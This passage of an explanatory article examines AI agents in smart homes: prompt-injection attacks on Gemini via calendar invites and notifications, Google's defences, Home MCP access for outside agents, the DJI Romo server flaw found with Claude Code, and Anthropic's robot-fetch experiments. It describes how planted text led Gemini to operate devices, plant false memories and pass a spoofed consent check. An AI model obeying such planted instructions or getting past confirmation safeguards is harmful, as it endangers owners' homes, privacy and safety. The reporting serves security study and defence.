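The mild ratings are probably right for an attack that turns a boiler on. A working thermostat limits how hot the water gets, and a few days of wasted energy should cost less than $100, the study's limit for a minor financial loss. Turning the heating off could do more damage. The researchers did not try it, but the Home agent also controls thermostats. If the heating goes off in an empty house during a hard frost, the pipes can freeze and burst, and switching it back on would not undo the water damage. Repairs that cost between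 $1,000 and $10,000 would be "severe" on the study's scale and would raise the risk from high to very high.

The ratings for an open window are harder to follow. The researchers count a possible burglary as a safety risk and rate it severe. But they rate the financial impact as negligible, which they define as no loss, even though a burglar would normally take something. The overall rating of critical comes from privacy, because somebody could photograph the residents through the window. This fits the demonstration quite well, since a raised shutter lets people see in but does not by itself let them climb in. If a real window were opened, the owner could close it from a phone, but that would not recover anything already stolen.

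Nassi and colleagues recommend that assistants report every action they have taken and offer a button to undo it. Both features are worth having, but they work best in harmless cases, when the user is looking at the phone and the action has no lasting effect.

### What Google changed

The researchers reported their findings on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop defences. In a response dated 26 June, which the study prints in full, Google said it had deployed several layers of protection and tested them with the original prompts and many variations. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes the layers in more detail. They address different steps of the attack, and some are unrelated to home devices.

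The most relevant change is that Google now requires the user's explicit approval for risky operations that involve Workspace data (emails, files and calendars), several applications at once, or control of a device. This deals with the delay, because Gemini needs approval before it opens the shutters, however long ago the invitation arrived. The safeguard fails if the user approves without reading or does not understand the request.

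Content classifiers work earlier in the process. These separate machine-learning models scan emails, files and other content for malicious instructions and remove any they find before Gemini uses the text. If a classifier detects the invitation, the attack stops at the second step and the user has nothing to decide. But a classifier only detects instructions that resemble those it was trained on, so an attacker can keep rewording the same command until one version gets through.

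Google also uses "security thought reinforcement", which surrounds outside content with reminders for the model to do the user's task and ignore other instructions. Like Google's training of its Gemini 2.5 models on examples of attacks, the reminders make the model less likely to obey an attacker but can't rule it out. Google DeepMind (2025) describes an automated system that constantly attacks Gemini to find weaknesses.

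Two other layers of defence do little to protect the devices in a home. Gemini removes suspicious web addresses from its answers, which helps against leaks and phishing, but a command to a boiler doesn't contain a web address. Google also notifies users when it has blocked an attack, but this doesn't help when it fails to detect one.

One of the defences the researchers propose is for the assistant to work out its next step twice, once with the outside text in the conversation and once without it, and ask the user for approval if the results differ. The assistant would respond to "thanks" politely without the invitation but would open a window with it, so the comparison would expose the attack. Google's June 2025 list of defences does not include this method, which would presumably mean running the model twice for many requests.

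Nassi and colleagues estimate that, with their full set of defences in place, an attacker would need expert knowledge of AI, a cluster of specialised processors, inside knowledge of the safeguards and months of preparation. The average likelihood score then falls to about 1.17, just below the 1.2 boundary between "unlikely" and "moderately likely". The researchers based these figures on judgment and did not test the defences. Two of the defences, keeping each agent's context private and preventing agents from launching each other, were already at least partly in place when the attack succeeded.

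### Whether the fixes held

Within two months of Google's response, SafeBreach had found another way to operate the home. It reported the new attack to Google on 17 August 2025 and published it the following June in *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026).

This time the attacker's instructions arrived in an ordinary message. Gemini on Android can read out a phone's notifications, so any app that produces them, such as WhatsApp, Slack or SMS, could carry the instructions. Google's earlier fix worked against the old method, and Gemini refused every time the researcher retried the delayed trigger.

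The researcher then noticed that Gemini would open a window if it had just asked the user for permission and the user had said yes. SafeBreach inferred that the new safeguard probably checked whether the user's reply made sense as consent, given Gemini's last output. The new attack added a request for permission to the conversation that the user did not notice or understand. The user said yes to a different, harmless question, and the safeguard accepted the answer as permission.

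With this method SafeBreach again controlled windows, a boiler and lights. It also stored false information in Gemini's long-term memory and scheduled a task that would read the victim's recent messages every day, neither of which the researchers had managed with the calendar. The memory belongs to the Google account, not the phone, so a false entry applies on every device where the victim uses Gemini with that account, as The Hacker News (2026) points out.

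On 14 November 2025 Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had stopped the attacks. The change was on Google's servers, so users did not have to install anything. SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* gives the same dates. An attacker who knew the method could therefore still have operated somebody's home for at least some weeks after Google had declared its defences effective.

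The episode also suggests that the researchers overestimated how much effort a determined attacker needs. They had estimated that a successful attack would take inside knowledge and expensive equipment, but SafeBreach worked out the safeguard's behaviour by trial and error. This was not a direct test of their estimate, because Google had not adopted all the defences on their list.

The attack exposed a weakness in asking for confirmation through conversation. The attacker's text could influence what Gemini asked, and the safeguard relied on the resulting exchange as evidence of what the user wanted. In a safer design, ordinary software would display the device, the action and an approval button in a part of the screen that the model can't write to. That is awkward for a voice assistant, whose users may be driving or cooking. Improving only the classifier would leave the weakness in place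 for any malicious message it fails to recognise.

A second calendar attack became public in January 2026. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) reports that the security company Miggo hid instructions in the description of an invitation. When the user asked about their schedule, Gemini wrote a summary of their private meetings into a new calendar event, then gave a harmless answer. The attacker could read the new event in many companies' calendars.

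Miggo's attack did not involve home devices or have to wait for a later reply. Gemini read the invitation and created the event with the same calendar's tools, so a rule against launching a different agent would not have caught the attack. The 2025 study had recommended requiring approval whenever an agent uses a second tool to answer one request, which would probably have exposed it. Android Authority's *This Gemini Calendar trick turns a simple invite into a privacy nightmare* (2026) reports that, according to Miggo's head of research, the method worked despite the changes Google had made after the SafeBreach study. Google has since blocked this method too.

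So Google's fixes have blocked the attacks that prompted them, but researchers have found new ones. Google no longer claims to have solved the problem. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes for the company's AI security team that it is not one "you 'solve' and move on" from. He describes a cycle in which Google collects new attacks, generates variations on them and retrains its classifiers. Google keeps fixed rules, such as which tools Gemini may use one after another and when it must ask the user, in a central system that staff can change quickly. Gavish reports that training has made attacks on Gemini less successful, but he gives no success rate, so outsiders can't tell how often they still succeed.

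### Real households

There is no documented case of anyone using these methods against a real household. Wen told Wired in August 2025 that malicious hackers had not exploited the flaws in the original study, and that real-world prompt injection attacks were "exceedingly rare". Google runs Gemini's servers, so it is best placed to know, but it also has an interest in saying so. Wen made the statement before Google had fixed the notification attack. Victims probably wouldn't recognize an attack either, because someone who comes home to a warm boiler is likely to blame the timer or another member of the family.

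Criminals already use calendar invitations for ordinary fraud. TechSpot's *PSA* relays a warning from the security company Sublime that reports of phishing through work calendars have surged. Those messages are meant to deceive a person and do not involve Gemini or home devices, but they reach the calendar in the same way.

Users can close that route by setting Google Calendar to add invitations only after they respond by email. The setting does not affect messages that arrive as notifications. Disconnecting Google Home from Gemini protects the house against both routes, but users can then no longer control the house through Gemini. Nassi and colleagues advise users to consider whether each such permission is worth the risk.

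Google is putting Gemini into more homes. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*, when a household switches to the new assistant, it runs on all compatible speakers and displays, including any added later, and everyone in the home can use it immediately. The 2025 researchers attacked the home through the mobile app, so their results do not establish whether speakers have the same weakness. SafeBreach considers voice assistants especially exposed because they open the microphone after asking a question, and the user's natural reply gives an attacker the second turn that a delayed action requires.

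## Google Home's connection for outside agents

Until September 2026, people who wanted an agent other than Gemini to control a Google Home household had to get the agent to build the connection itself, according to Xataka's *Google ya permite a cualquier agente de IA que controle tu casa*. On 16 September, Google opened early access to Home MCP, an official MCP server through which outside agents can read and control the devices in a home. *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents* (Constantin, 2026) lists the agents Google names: Claude, Google's programming tool Antigravity, and OpenClaw and Hermes, which are open-source agents that people can run on their own computers. Any other agent that supports MCP can also connect.

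Early access works only in English and is limited to US subscribers to Google Home Premium Advanced, which costs $20 a month. Google does not let any of these agents unlock a door. This rule is stricter than Home Assistant's defaults, but it covers only a small part of what an agent can do in a house or learn about it.

### What an agent can do

An agent can list the rooms and devices, check each device's current state and send commands, according to Tom's Guide's *Google just made a huge smart home move*. The agent can also search past device states and a chronological log of events. If the owner asks what happened while they were out, the agent can answer using data from the doorbell, cameras and lights.

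Google's early testers used agents for more than switching lamps. Constantin describes an agent that summarises footage from several cameras, so that a parent can ask what the children did when they got home and receive the clips. Agents can also work out from the history how many loads of laundry the household ran in a week. An agent can announce through a Google Home speaker that it has finished a long task, or build a dashboard for the owner to use in place of Google's app.

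Jennifer Pattison Tuohy of The Verge had already used Claude to set up Home Assistant, and found that it handled troubleshooting and automations easily. According to Xataka, she thinks the real change is that agents can now access the home's underlying data and controls, since switching a light is nothing new. This access is useful but also risky, because the history an agent needs to explain why a dryer keeps stopping also shows when somebody was home to load it.

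### Setting it up, and who holds which credential

Home MCP is a consumer product with a developer's set-up procedure. Following Constantin's account, the owner has to:

1. Create a project in Google Cloud, where developers register software that uses Google's services, and enable the Home API in it.
2. Configure an OAuth consent screen, the page on which Google will ask whether to grant access.
3. Obtain a client ID and a client secret. The ID tells Google which app is asking, and the secret proves that the request really comes from that app.
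4. Enter the right redirect address for the agent, to which Google sends the browser after sign-in.
5. Publish the app.

The owner then signs in and agrees to the access. In a standard OAuth arrangement of this kind, the credentials end up in different hands:

| Credential | Who holds it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Google password | The owner | Signs the owner in to Google; the agent does not need it |
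| Client ID and secret | The owner, who copies them to the agent | Identify the app when it requests a token |
| Access token | The agent | Accompanies each request to Home MCP |

Where the agent's token is held depends on the product. Claude connects from Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic holds the token. If OpenClaw runs on a laptop in the house, the token is on that laptop, and malware there may be able to steal it.

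Home MCP requires the owner's authorization before an agent can connect, although Engadget's *Google Home is going agentic via integration with the MCP standard* repeats the criticism that MCP does not enforce authentication. The greater weakness is that owners may not understand the setup. Google suggests asking the agent to configure the connection, and the prompt Google supplied for this still pointed to a test address when Constantin looked. An owner who follows that suggestion lets the agent arrange its own access to the house, and may approve the consent screen without knowing what the earlier steps did.

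### A ban that the server enforces

Xataka reports that Home MCP limits how many requests an agent can make and prohibits sensitive actions such as unlocking doors. Google's server applies the ban, so the ban does not depend on the model's judgment.

The server refuses a call to open the front door whether it results from a planted email, the owner's request, or a stolen token, even if the owner approved the call on a confirmation screen. A warning in the model's instructions would only make the call less likely. Google doesn't train most of the models that connect or write their main instructions, so only a rule on its own server can apply equally to all of them.

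The ban inconveniences owners, who can't ask Claude to let in a plumber while they are at work. Google reserves unlocking for people with phones. In November it introduced digital home keys, which let Android users open compatible front doors, according to its overview of new features.

The ban also applies only to requests that go through Home MCP. An agent may still be able to open the same lock through Home Assistant, if the lock is connected there and the agent has full access, or through a connector from the lock's manufacturer. An owner who relies on Google's rule therefore has to know every other way the agent can reach the lock.

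### Heating, shutters and cameras

The launch reports give only one example of a blocked action, and it involves doors. Google's older rules for device makers suggest what else it considers sensitive. As of March 2026, its developer policies required a second check of the user before any operation that leaves a device "non-secure or disabled". Google's examples are unlocking a door, turning off a camera, disabling a security system and opening a device that may raise a safety concern. The check can be a PIN or a confirmation on a secured phone.

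If Home MCP blocks everything on that list, an agent can't turn off a camera either. But the policies predate Home MCP, so the two lists may not match. The second check can't reliably replace a ban, because manufacturers that connect their devices through the cloud may let users opt out of it once they have set it up.

The list does not include heating. Turning down a thermostat doesn't make it insecure or, in the ordinary sense, disable it, but doing so before a hard frost could cause more damage than leaving a door unlocked. The limit on the number of requests doesn't prevent this, because it takes only one command.

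The reported ban would not clearly stop an outside agent from raising a flat's shutters, as the 2025 attack on Gemini did. A garage door might count as a device with a safety concern, but a living-room blind probably would not. It is also unclear which of these devices an agent can operate. Constantin writes that a connected agent reaches every device, whereas ID.nl's *Gemini in Google Home wordt slimmer* describes an early version that could control only certain devices.

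### What changed in November

On 11 November 2026 Google expanded what agents can do. TecnoAndroid's *Google Home si aggiorna* (2026) and GoogleWatchBlog's *Google Home* (2026) report that agents can now view, create and update automations, the stored rules that operate a home's devices automatically. Agents can work with automations that the owner made in Google's app as well as those made through Home MCP.

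| | At launch | Since 11 November |
|---|---|---|
| Read device states and history | Yes | Yes |
| Control devices | Yes | Yes, with more functions |
| Create and change automations | Reportedly not | Yes |
| Delete automations | Reportedly not | No, but agents can disable them |
| Unlock doors | No | No |

The entries for automations at launch are based on ID.nl, which contrasts the new powers with what agents could do "until now". The November update also extended support for thermostats, fans, air purifiers, robot vacuums, kitchen appliances, electric car chargers, and smoke and carbon monoxide alarms. GoogleWatchBlog also reports that agents can check the "Browserverlauf" (German for "browser history"). This is almost certainly a mistranslation, since TecnoAndroid's account of the same update mentions only history, and Home MCP deals with devices.

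An automation is riskier than a single command because it keeps running after the conversation ends. If a model misunderstands a request and turns off the heating, the owner may notice that evening, but if it writes a rule that turns off the heating whenever the house is empty, the mistake can go unnoticed until the family goes away in January. Disconnecting the agent would probably not stop the rule, since it is stored in Google Home.

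The limit on deletion preserves the owner's work, because a disabled automation can be switched back on. But the automation does nothing while it is disabled. If an agent disables a rule that heats the house in cold weather, the pipes could freeze before the owner notices.

Sensitive actions remain blocked, but neither report explains how the block applies to existing automations. For example, an owner may already have a rule that turns off the indoor cameras when the family comes home. An agent that can't turn off the cameras directly might still do so by changing when that rule runs, unless Google checks every action in an automation before accepting the change.

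Google released another update on 25 November. Infobae's *Google mejora la velocidad y fluidez de Gemini para el Hogar* (2026) describes faster voice commands, a siren control for outdoor cameras and easier thermostat schedules, but reports no further change to Home MCP.

### A history of when nobody is home

A ban on unlocking doors keeps an agent from letting a burglar in, but the agent could still reveal when the house is empty, which would help a burglar break in by force.

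A home's event history can reveal where people have been and when they came home. In release notes from the months before Home MCP, Google (2026) suggests asking Gemini "When did the nanny come home?", "Where is my wife's car?" and "What happened while I was at work today?" Home MCP lets outside agents search the event history for patterns over several weeks. Even without cameras, if the lights come on at about six every weekday and stay off for the first two weeks of August, the household's working hours and holiday are fairly clear.

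Google's cameras can name a person in an automation only if the household has enabled a feature called Familiar Faces. Leaving it off keeps names out of these events, but a description such as "person leaves with suitcase" would still be useful to a burglar. The descriptions are also becoming more detailed. Home MCP requires the Premium Advanced plan, and Google says that descriptions on this plan have been able to include sounds such as barking dogs and breaking glass since November.

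If the agent can also read and send email, a planted instruction could make it tell a stranger when the family is usually out. No device would be operated, so the owner would have nothing to notice. Withdrawing the agent's access afterwards would stop it from reading more data, but would not retrieve what it had already sent or what its operator had stored.

One person signs in and consents for everybody the cameras record. The function that lets a parent check that the children are home safely also lets a jealous husband find out when his wife left and who came to the door. Google's policies address a narrower version of this problem by forbidding makers of connected doorbells to log information about who is at the door without that person's express consent. It is much less clear whether a subscriber who asks Claude to keep a list of visitors has to follow the same rule.

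### Who answers for the agent

Google warns that connecting an agent to Home MCP "can result in unexpected or even undesired behavior," depending on the agent. Constantin found the warning in the developer documentation, while Digital Trends attributes the words to Taylor Lehman, who manages the Google Home and Nest products. Lehman also advises users to read Google's developer policies and terms of service before connecting an agent.

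That advice is odd for an owner who only wants to ask about the laundry, but it fits the set-up procedure. The owner creates the Cloud project and publishes the app, and so looks like the developer on paper. The developer policies are written for companies. They prohibit using Google Home data to train AI models, require that changes to device settings be easily reversible, and oblige developers to tell Google in writing about certain security breaches. An owner can't inspect what Anthropic does with the data or undo the damage from a burst pipe. Google may never enforce these duties against an owner, but the arrangement makes it easier for Google to argue that the agent was the owner's responsibility.

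Google decides which actions its server refuses. The agent's developer decides how the agent treats text from strangers and when it asks for confirmation. The owner chooses which agent to connect to Google Home and can disconnect it, but usually can't test how the two work together.

This division matters most when a vulnerability needs fixing. After the calendar attack, Google could change both Gemini and the safeguards around it because it ran the whole system. If a similar attack works on Claude through Home MCP, Google can block the action or the account, but only Anthropic can change how Claude handles the calendar entry. With OpenClaw, there may be no company that can make such a change, since the owner runs the software, chooses the model and decides when to install an update.

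## A robot vacuum and a robot dog: device control written with a model's help

Home Assistant and Google each supply a ready-made connection between an agent and a house. An owner whose device has no such connection can now ask a model to write one. The model writes a program before the device moves, and a person then uses the program to operate the device, often with no language model involved.

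In February 2026, a man in Barcelona who had written a control program for his robot vacuum with a model's help found that it also reached thousands of strangers' vacuums. Six months earlier, Anthropic had asked two teams of employees to operate a robot dog and let only one team use Claude. The vacuum incident is mainly a lesson about the manufacturer's server, and the robot dog test is better evidence of how much a model helps.

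### A gamepad for the vacuum

Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer who leads AI strategy at a holiday rental management company, bought a Romo, the first robot vacuum from the Chinese drone maker DJI. He wanted to drive it with a PlayStation 5 controller for fun. Sean Hollister reported the outcome for The Verge on 14 February 2026, and Digitpatrox's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* reprints his article.

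A Romo and its owner's phone app communicate through DJI's servers. To replace the app, Azdoufal had to know the content and format of the messages between the vacuum and the servers. According to PC Gamer, he used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to analyse that traffic, a form of *reverse engineering* (working out how a system operates without the maker's documentation). He then extracted the access token that identified him as the owner of his Romo, and his own app used it to log in.

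Roughly 7,000 vacuums responded. Each sent a message every three seconds with details such as its serial number, the rooms it was cleaning and the obstacles it had encountered.

Hollister at first suspected that Claude had hallucinated the robots. To check, he asked a colleague who was reviewing a Romo to share its 14-digit serial number. With only that number, Azdoufal correctly reported that the vacuum was cleaning the living room and had 80% of its battery left. Within minutes he also had an accurate floor plan of the colleague's home, which was in another country.

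### How many vacuums, and what he could see

Three different numbers appear in the press, and they are compatible.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 6,700 | DJI devices that Azdoufal's laptop recorded in nine minutes during a demonstration on 10 February |
| About 7,000 | Romo vacuums that responded to him, in 24 countries |
| Over 10,000 | The vacuums together with DJI's portable power stations, which use the same servers |

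Lichtenberg (2026) in Fortune gives "nearly 7,000", and TechSpot gives the total of more than 10,000. None of these figures is the number of homes at risk, and the flaw may have affected more vacuums in January than anyone counted in February. *A simple attack method provided access to thousands of DJI Romo robovacs*, a notice on an Azerbaijani government site, puts the number of *active* devices at about 7,000, and a vacuum that was switched off would presumably not have been counted. DJI had also installed a partial fix two days before the demonstration.

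Hollister watched the status messages arrive and saw the floor plan. Azdoufal could also use a vacuum's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, to find its rough location. The evidence for access to the cameras, microphones and steering is weaker, because Hollister relied partly on Azdoufal's word. Azdoufal said he had tested these with a friend, but DJI had blocked them on the colleague's vacuum by the day of the demonstration. Azdoufal could still show live video from his own Romo without entering its security PIN. Gonzague Dambricourt, a technology executive in France, said he had also watched his own vacuum's camera through a copy of the app, before pairing the vacuum.

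DJI acknowledged that the flaw created a "theoretical potential" for strangers to see live video. There is no report that Azdoufal watched anyone who had not agreed to it, though some retellings give that impression. DroneXL (2026) describes footage of him driving strangers' vacuums and watching their living rooms. The law firm Baker McKenzie writes that he could "view" a journalist's vacuum cleaning the living room, but Hollister describes a status report and a map.

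### Ana's token and Ben's vacuum

Suppose Ana and Ben each own a Romo. The vacuums communicate over MQTT, a messaging system in which a central server, called a *broker*, sorts messages by topic. Ben's vacuum publishes its messages under Ben's topic, and his phone app subscribes to that topic to receive them. A program can also subscribe to a group of topics at once.

When Ana signs in, she gets a token. Her phone app sends the token to the broker and requests her vacuum's messages, and the broker delivers them. Ana then writes her own app, which sends the same token but requests messages from Ben's vacuum. The broker delivers those too, because it checks that the token is genuine but not whether Ben's vacuum belongs to Ana.

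The difference comes down to one condition. This is a sketch of the logic, not DJI's code:

```python
# Authentication only
if is_valid(token):
    deliver(topic)

# Authentication and authorization
if is_valid(token) and owns(account_of(token), device_of(topic)):
    deliver(topic)
```

| Request | Authentication only | With authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Someone without a token asks for Ben's vacuum | Refused | Refused |
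| Ana asks for her own vacuum | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ana asks for Ben's vacuum | Allowed | Refused |
| Ana asks for every vacuum | Allowed | Refused, or limited to her own |

Such a fault can go unnoticed for a long time, because in normal use the manufacturer's app requests data only from the user's own vacuum, and the server returns it correctly. A tester who thinks to check can find the fault with two accounts, by signing in as Ana and requesting Ben's data.

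Ben could not have protected himself, even with a stronger password, because Ana never needed his password. According to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*, someone could have used the vacuums for surveillance without their owners knowing.

DJI stressed that the Romo had always encrypted its communication with the server using TLS, the standard that also protects web pages. Hollister had written that everything was visible in cleartext, meaning unencrypted. Both were right about different points on the route. TLS hides Ben's messages from someone listening in between his vacuum and the broker. The broker then decrypts them and sends them to any subscriber it accepts, including Ana's laptop. Azdoufal said that TLS protects the connection but doesn't hide its contents from other authorized participants.

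Storing the data in a particular country would not have solved the problem either. DJI said that Romo data, including data from Europe, was on servers in the United States. From Barcelona, Azdoufal could connect to DJI's live servers for the US, the EU and China, and to a test server.

### DJI's fixes and its certificates

DJI says it discovered the flaw itself during an internal review in late January. Its first fix, on 8 February, did not reach all of its servers, and a second on 10 February covered the rest. Owners did not have to do anything.

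DJI announced the fix too early. Shortly before 12:30 p.m. New York time on 10 February, it told The Verge that it had resolved the issue the previous week. About half an hour later, Hollister watched thousands of vacuums, including The Verge's own review unit, report to Azdoufal's laptop. By the next morning, the laptop could no longer reach any of them.

According to DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement*, two independent researchers reported the same flaw after the company had found it. Azdoufal doubts that DJI found it first. The fix of 8 February shows that DJI was working on the problem before The Verge published anything, but not who noticed it first.

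DJI's statements about misuse also differ slightly. In February it attributed nearly all the activity it had identified to researchers testing their own devices, "with only a handful of potential exceptions". It later said the activity came "primarily" from researchers and that it had found no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data. Both statements can be true, but DJI hasn't explained the potential exceptions.

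Azdoufal had found other weaknesses, including the PIN bypass on an owner's own camera and one so serious that The Verge withheld its details. DroneXL reported on 17 February that DJI had promised to fix the remaining problem within weeks.

DJI's *Your Home, Your Data, Your Control* lists three security certifications that the Romo received in 2025, before the incident. One confirmed, among other things, that the vacuum had no default passwords and could install updates securely. Another involved an audit of the device's code and penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in. But the missing check was on DJI's server, so a vacuum could meet every requirement for the device itself and still send its floor plan to a stranger.

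DJI has since had the Romo P2 and the phone app tested by the German inspection company TÜV SÜD, which found nothing above low risk. DJI's summary of the test mentions the vacuum and the app, but not the servers. A planned "Local Data Mode" may protect owners more. When it is on, the vacuum will process all its data itself and upload no video or maps, so a server that failed to check ownership would expose much less.

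### What Claude contributed

The flaw was DJI's and existed before Azdoufal opened Claude Code. It would have been just as serious if he had written his app by hand. He used a genuine token that DJI had issued for his own vacuum, and he says he did not have to break any protection to get in.

Other manufacturers have had similar failures without any known help from a language model. In 2024 attackers took over Ecovacs vacuums, chased pets with them and shouted racist slurs through them. In 2025 South Korean agencies reported that a flaw in a Dreame vacuum could let hackers watch its camera feed live. The security specialist Schneier was not surprised by the Romo case, writing in *Hacking a Robot Vacuum* (2026) that "we already knew" connected devices were insecure.

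Claude made the flaw easier to reach. Normally, someone in Azdoufal's position would have to record the traffic, work out the structure of the messages and write a program to send and receive them. That takes patience and a fair amount of specialist knowledge, and the difficulty probably keeps curious owners of many devices away from the server. But it doesn't make the server itself any safer, and a manufacturer that relied on it has less protection once a model can do most of this work.

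How much time Claude saved him is unknown, because nobody timed the work or repeated it without a model. TechSpot calls the app "vibe-coded", meaning that he described what he wanted and let the model write the code. But he is an engineer who works with AI for a living, and although he isn't a security professional, he knew what a token was and how to use one. It's also unclear whether he or Claude decided to have the app request messages from more than one vacuum, which revealed the flaw.

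DJI's own history does not show whether a model's help reduces the skill needed to break into a device. *Chinese Drone Giant DJI Fixed This Major Security Vulnerability* (Vanian, 2018) reports that the security company Check Point found a flaw in 2018 that could have let hackers steal personal data and take control of fleets of drones. A hobbyist with a gamepad seems far less expert, but the flaw on the Romo's server was a different one and very basic. In 2017, the researcher Kevin Finisterre had reached DJI customers' passport scans and flight logs without any reverse engineering, using keys that the company's developers had left in public code. Separating the model's help from the weakness of the target would require giving two groups the same device and only one of them the model.

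### Two teams and a beach ball

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (November 2025) describes an experiment of this kind. In August 2025, the company randomly divided eight of its researchers and engineers into two teams of four and gave them a day in a warehouse to make four-legged robots fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude, but the other could still search the internet. None of the eight was a robotics expert, although a couple had entered Lego robotics competitions at school.

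The work had three phases:

1. Fetch the ball using the manufacturer's controller. This was only practice, and Team Claude did not use Claude for it.
2. Put the controller away and connect a computer to the robot. The teams had to receive data from its camera and its lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, then write a program for steering the robot and fetch the ball with that.
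3. Write a program that lets the robot find and fetch the ball without anyone steering it.

Anthropic divided these phases into eight tasks. Team Claude completed seven and the other team six. Team Claude took about half as long on the tasks both teams completed. Neither team completed the last task. Team Claude's robot could find the ball, walk to it and push it around, but could not bring it back.

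Claude helped most with connecting to the robot. There are several ways to do this, and some of the information online is wrong. The team without Claude believed a false claim, gave up on the easiest method too early and still had no connection by lunch. The organisers eventually gave them a hint. Even then, one member spent much of the day on the lidar and got it working only near the end.

This was also Azdoufal's first problem. Before an owner can steer a vacuum with a gamepad, somebody has to find out how the vacuum communicates, and the same is true of a boiler or a garage door. This is therefore the experiment's most relevant result for smart homes, more so than the score of seven to six.

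Once it had a connection, the team without Claude was faster at writing a program to steer the robot and at working out how to track its position. But its steering program was much less convenient, because it showed occasional still images where Team Claude's showed live video. On position tracking, Team Claude had an almost correct solution in about the same time, but with the coordinates flipped. It switched to a different approach, failed with it, then returned to fix the original bug. Team Claude wrote about nine times as much code as the other team over the day, and Anthropic admits that some of this was arguably a distraction.

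People on both teams suspected that the team without Claude would do better in a quiz on the robot's software library. Anthropic didn't give them one, so this is only an impression, but it matters for anyone who builds a connector with a model's help. An owner who doesn't understand the code can see that the lamp turns on, but can't tell whether the program also lets the neighbours control it.

### A robot heading for the other team's table

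At one point Team Claude told its robot to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds. The other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off before it hit anybody.

Anthropic attributes this to a human arithmetic error in a program that Claude had largely written. Security had not failed, since the team was authorized to operate the robot and the robot carried out a valid command exactly. The program never compared the distance with the space available, even though the robot had a sensor that could measure that space. The only safeguard that worked was a person standing within reach of the robot, and an owner operating a device from another city does not have that safeguard.

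Steering programs can include simple limits, such as a maximum distance per command or an automatic stop near an obstacle. Manufacturers' apps often have such limits, and an owner who replaces the app may lose them without noticing. People who ask a model for a program to make the robot walk may not think to request an automatic stop.

### How much weight the experiment can bear

Project Fetch compared only two teams on a single day. The gap between them might have been much smaller if the team without Claude had picked the right connection method in the morning, and it might have been larger without the hint. Random assignment guards against deliberate selection, but with four people on each team it can't ensure that the teams were equally good.

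The choice of participants also affects the result. All eight used Claude every day, so the team without it had to work without a familiar tool, and some of its members felt that their coding had become rusty. Anthropic expects a smaller difference among people less used to AI, who would need time to learn to use it and would miss it less. Anthropic was also testing its own product on its own staff, though it reported the tasks on which the team without Claude was faster.

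### Claude without the team

Before the experiment, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, its best model at the time, could do the tasks alone. It could not, and got stuck connecting to the robot. Ten months later, the company repeated the test with the newer Claude Opus 4.7. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes three trials in which a researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt, approved commands and told the model when to move to the next task.

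| | Team without Claude, 2025 | Team Claude, 2025 | Opus 4.7 alone, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that both teams completed | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| The same four plus one more | Not completed | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

The figures for Opus 4.7 are averages over the three trials. Opus 4.7 was about 19 times as fast as Team Claude on the four shared tasks and quickly found the best way to connect to the sensors. Its times varied little between trials, apart from one slow attempt at detecting the ball. Anthropic had not made a special effort to train the model for robotics.

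The sample is still small. The researchers did not ask the model to use the physical controller, and although they confirmed that the program it wrote worked, they did not time anyone fetching the ball with it. But the gap between ten minutes and three hours is too large for these limitations to explain. The biggest change is in the first step, which the model could not complete in 2025 and which had taken a team a whole morning.

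Opus 4.7 failed at the same point as the people. It could get the robot behind the ball and knock the ball roughly towards the start, but it could not control the ball well enough to bring it back. A person steering by hand sees the ball drift and corrects the next push, but the model's program did this poorly. An Anthropic researcher with more robotics experience did program the robot to fetch by itself.

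A later test with a drone found a similar limit. Anthropic's *Project Pilot* reports on a benchmark in which 15 models from three developers had to write software that makes a drone find a person in an office and follow them. The company Andon Labs designed and ran the benchmark, split the job into five parts, and compared each model's work with software its own staff had written with the help of coding agents.

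The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat the staff's software on four of the five parts in at least one of ten simulated runs, but on only three when Andon Labs averaged the runs. On the real drone, it followed a person more closely than the staff's software did, but it built a poor map of the office and flew the drone at a wall it had mistaken for a doorway. All of this took place at low speed in one office, with few people around.

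Anthropic estimates that models take about six months to do consistently what they have managed once. An owner who asks a model for a program to control the heating may see it work perfectly the first time and conclude too early that it is reliable.

Models also rely on a lot of work that manufacturers have already done. *Robot builds a robot's brain* (2025) describes an AI-generated command station for drones, but existing firmware, the software built into the aircraft, keeps the drone level. The paper suggests that AI may not yet be ready to write that part. Ilie and colleagues make a similar reservation about the robot dog, since none of their tasks required the model to control its joints. A smart home rarely needs anything so difficult. A boiler, for example, already has the controls it needs to heat water, so the model only has to find out how to send it commands.

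### How much an owner still has to know

These cases are good evidence that a model can help a programmer with no background in robotics or security connect to an unfamiliar device. They are much weaker evidence that it can do the same for people who can't program. Azdoufal is an engineer, and all eight participants in Project Fetch were technical staff at an AI company. The repeat with Opus 4.7 comes closest to testing this, because it required little more from the researcher than a cable, a prompt and some approvals. However, the researcher knew that the robot could be connected this way and could tell whether each task had worked.

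Azdoufal's case shows that such a project can succeed, but not how often that happens. Other owners have probably asked a model to connect their vacuum and ended up with code that does nothing, and no newspaper has written about them.

The robot dog was also easy to access, because the teams had it in front of them, the manufacturer allowed several kinds of connection, and there was no server in between that could block them. A well-protected cloud service would limit which devices a user could reach. If DJI's broker had checked who owned each vacuum, Claude could still have helped Azdoufal find the right message format, but the same app would have shown him only his own vacuum.

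None of the experiments tested whether the finished programs were secure. The teams were trying to make a robot walk, and the researchers measured how long that took. A steering program that accepted commands from anyone on the warehouse's network would have scored just as well. Commenting on Schneier's post, a reader named Clive Robinson expects manufacturers to start putting vibe-coded software in their devices too. If they do that without better testing, models will help create flaws like DJI's as well as find them.

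### What owners gain

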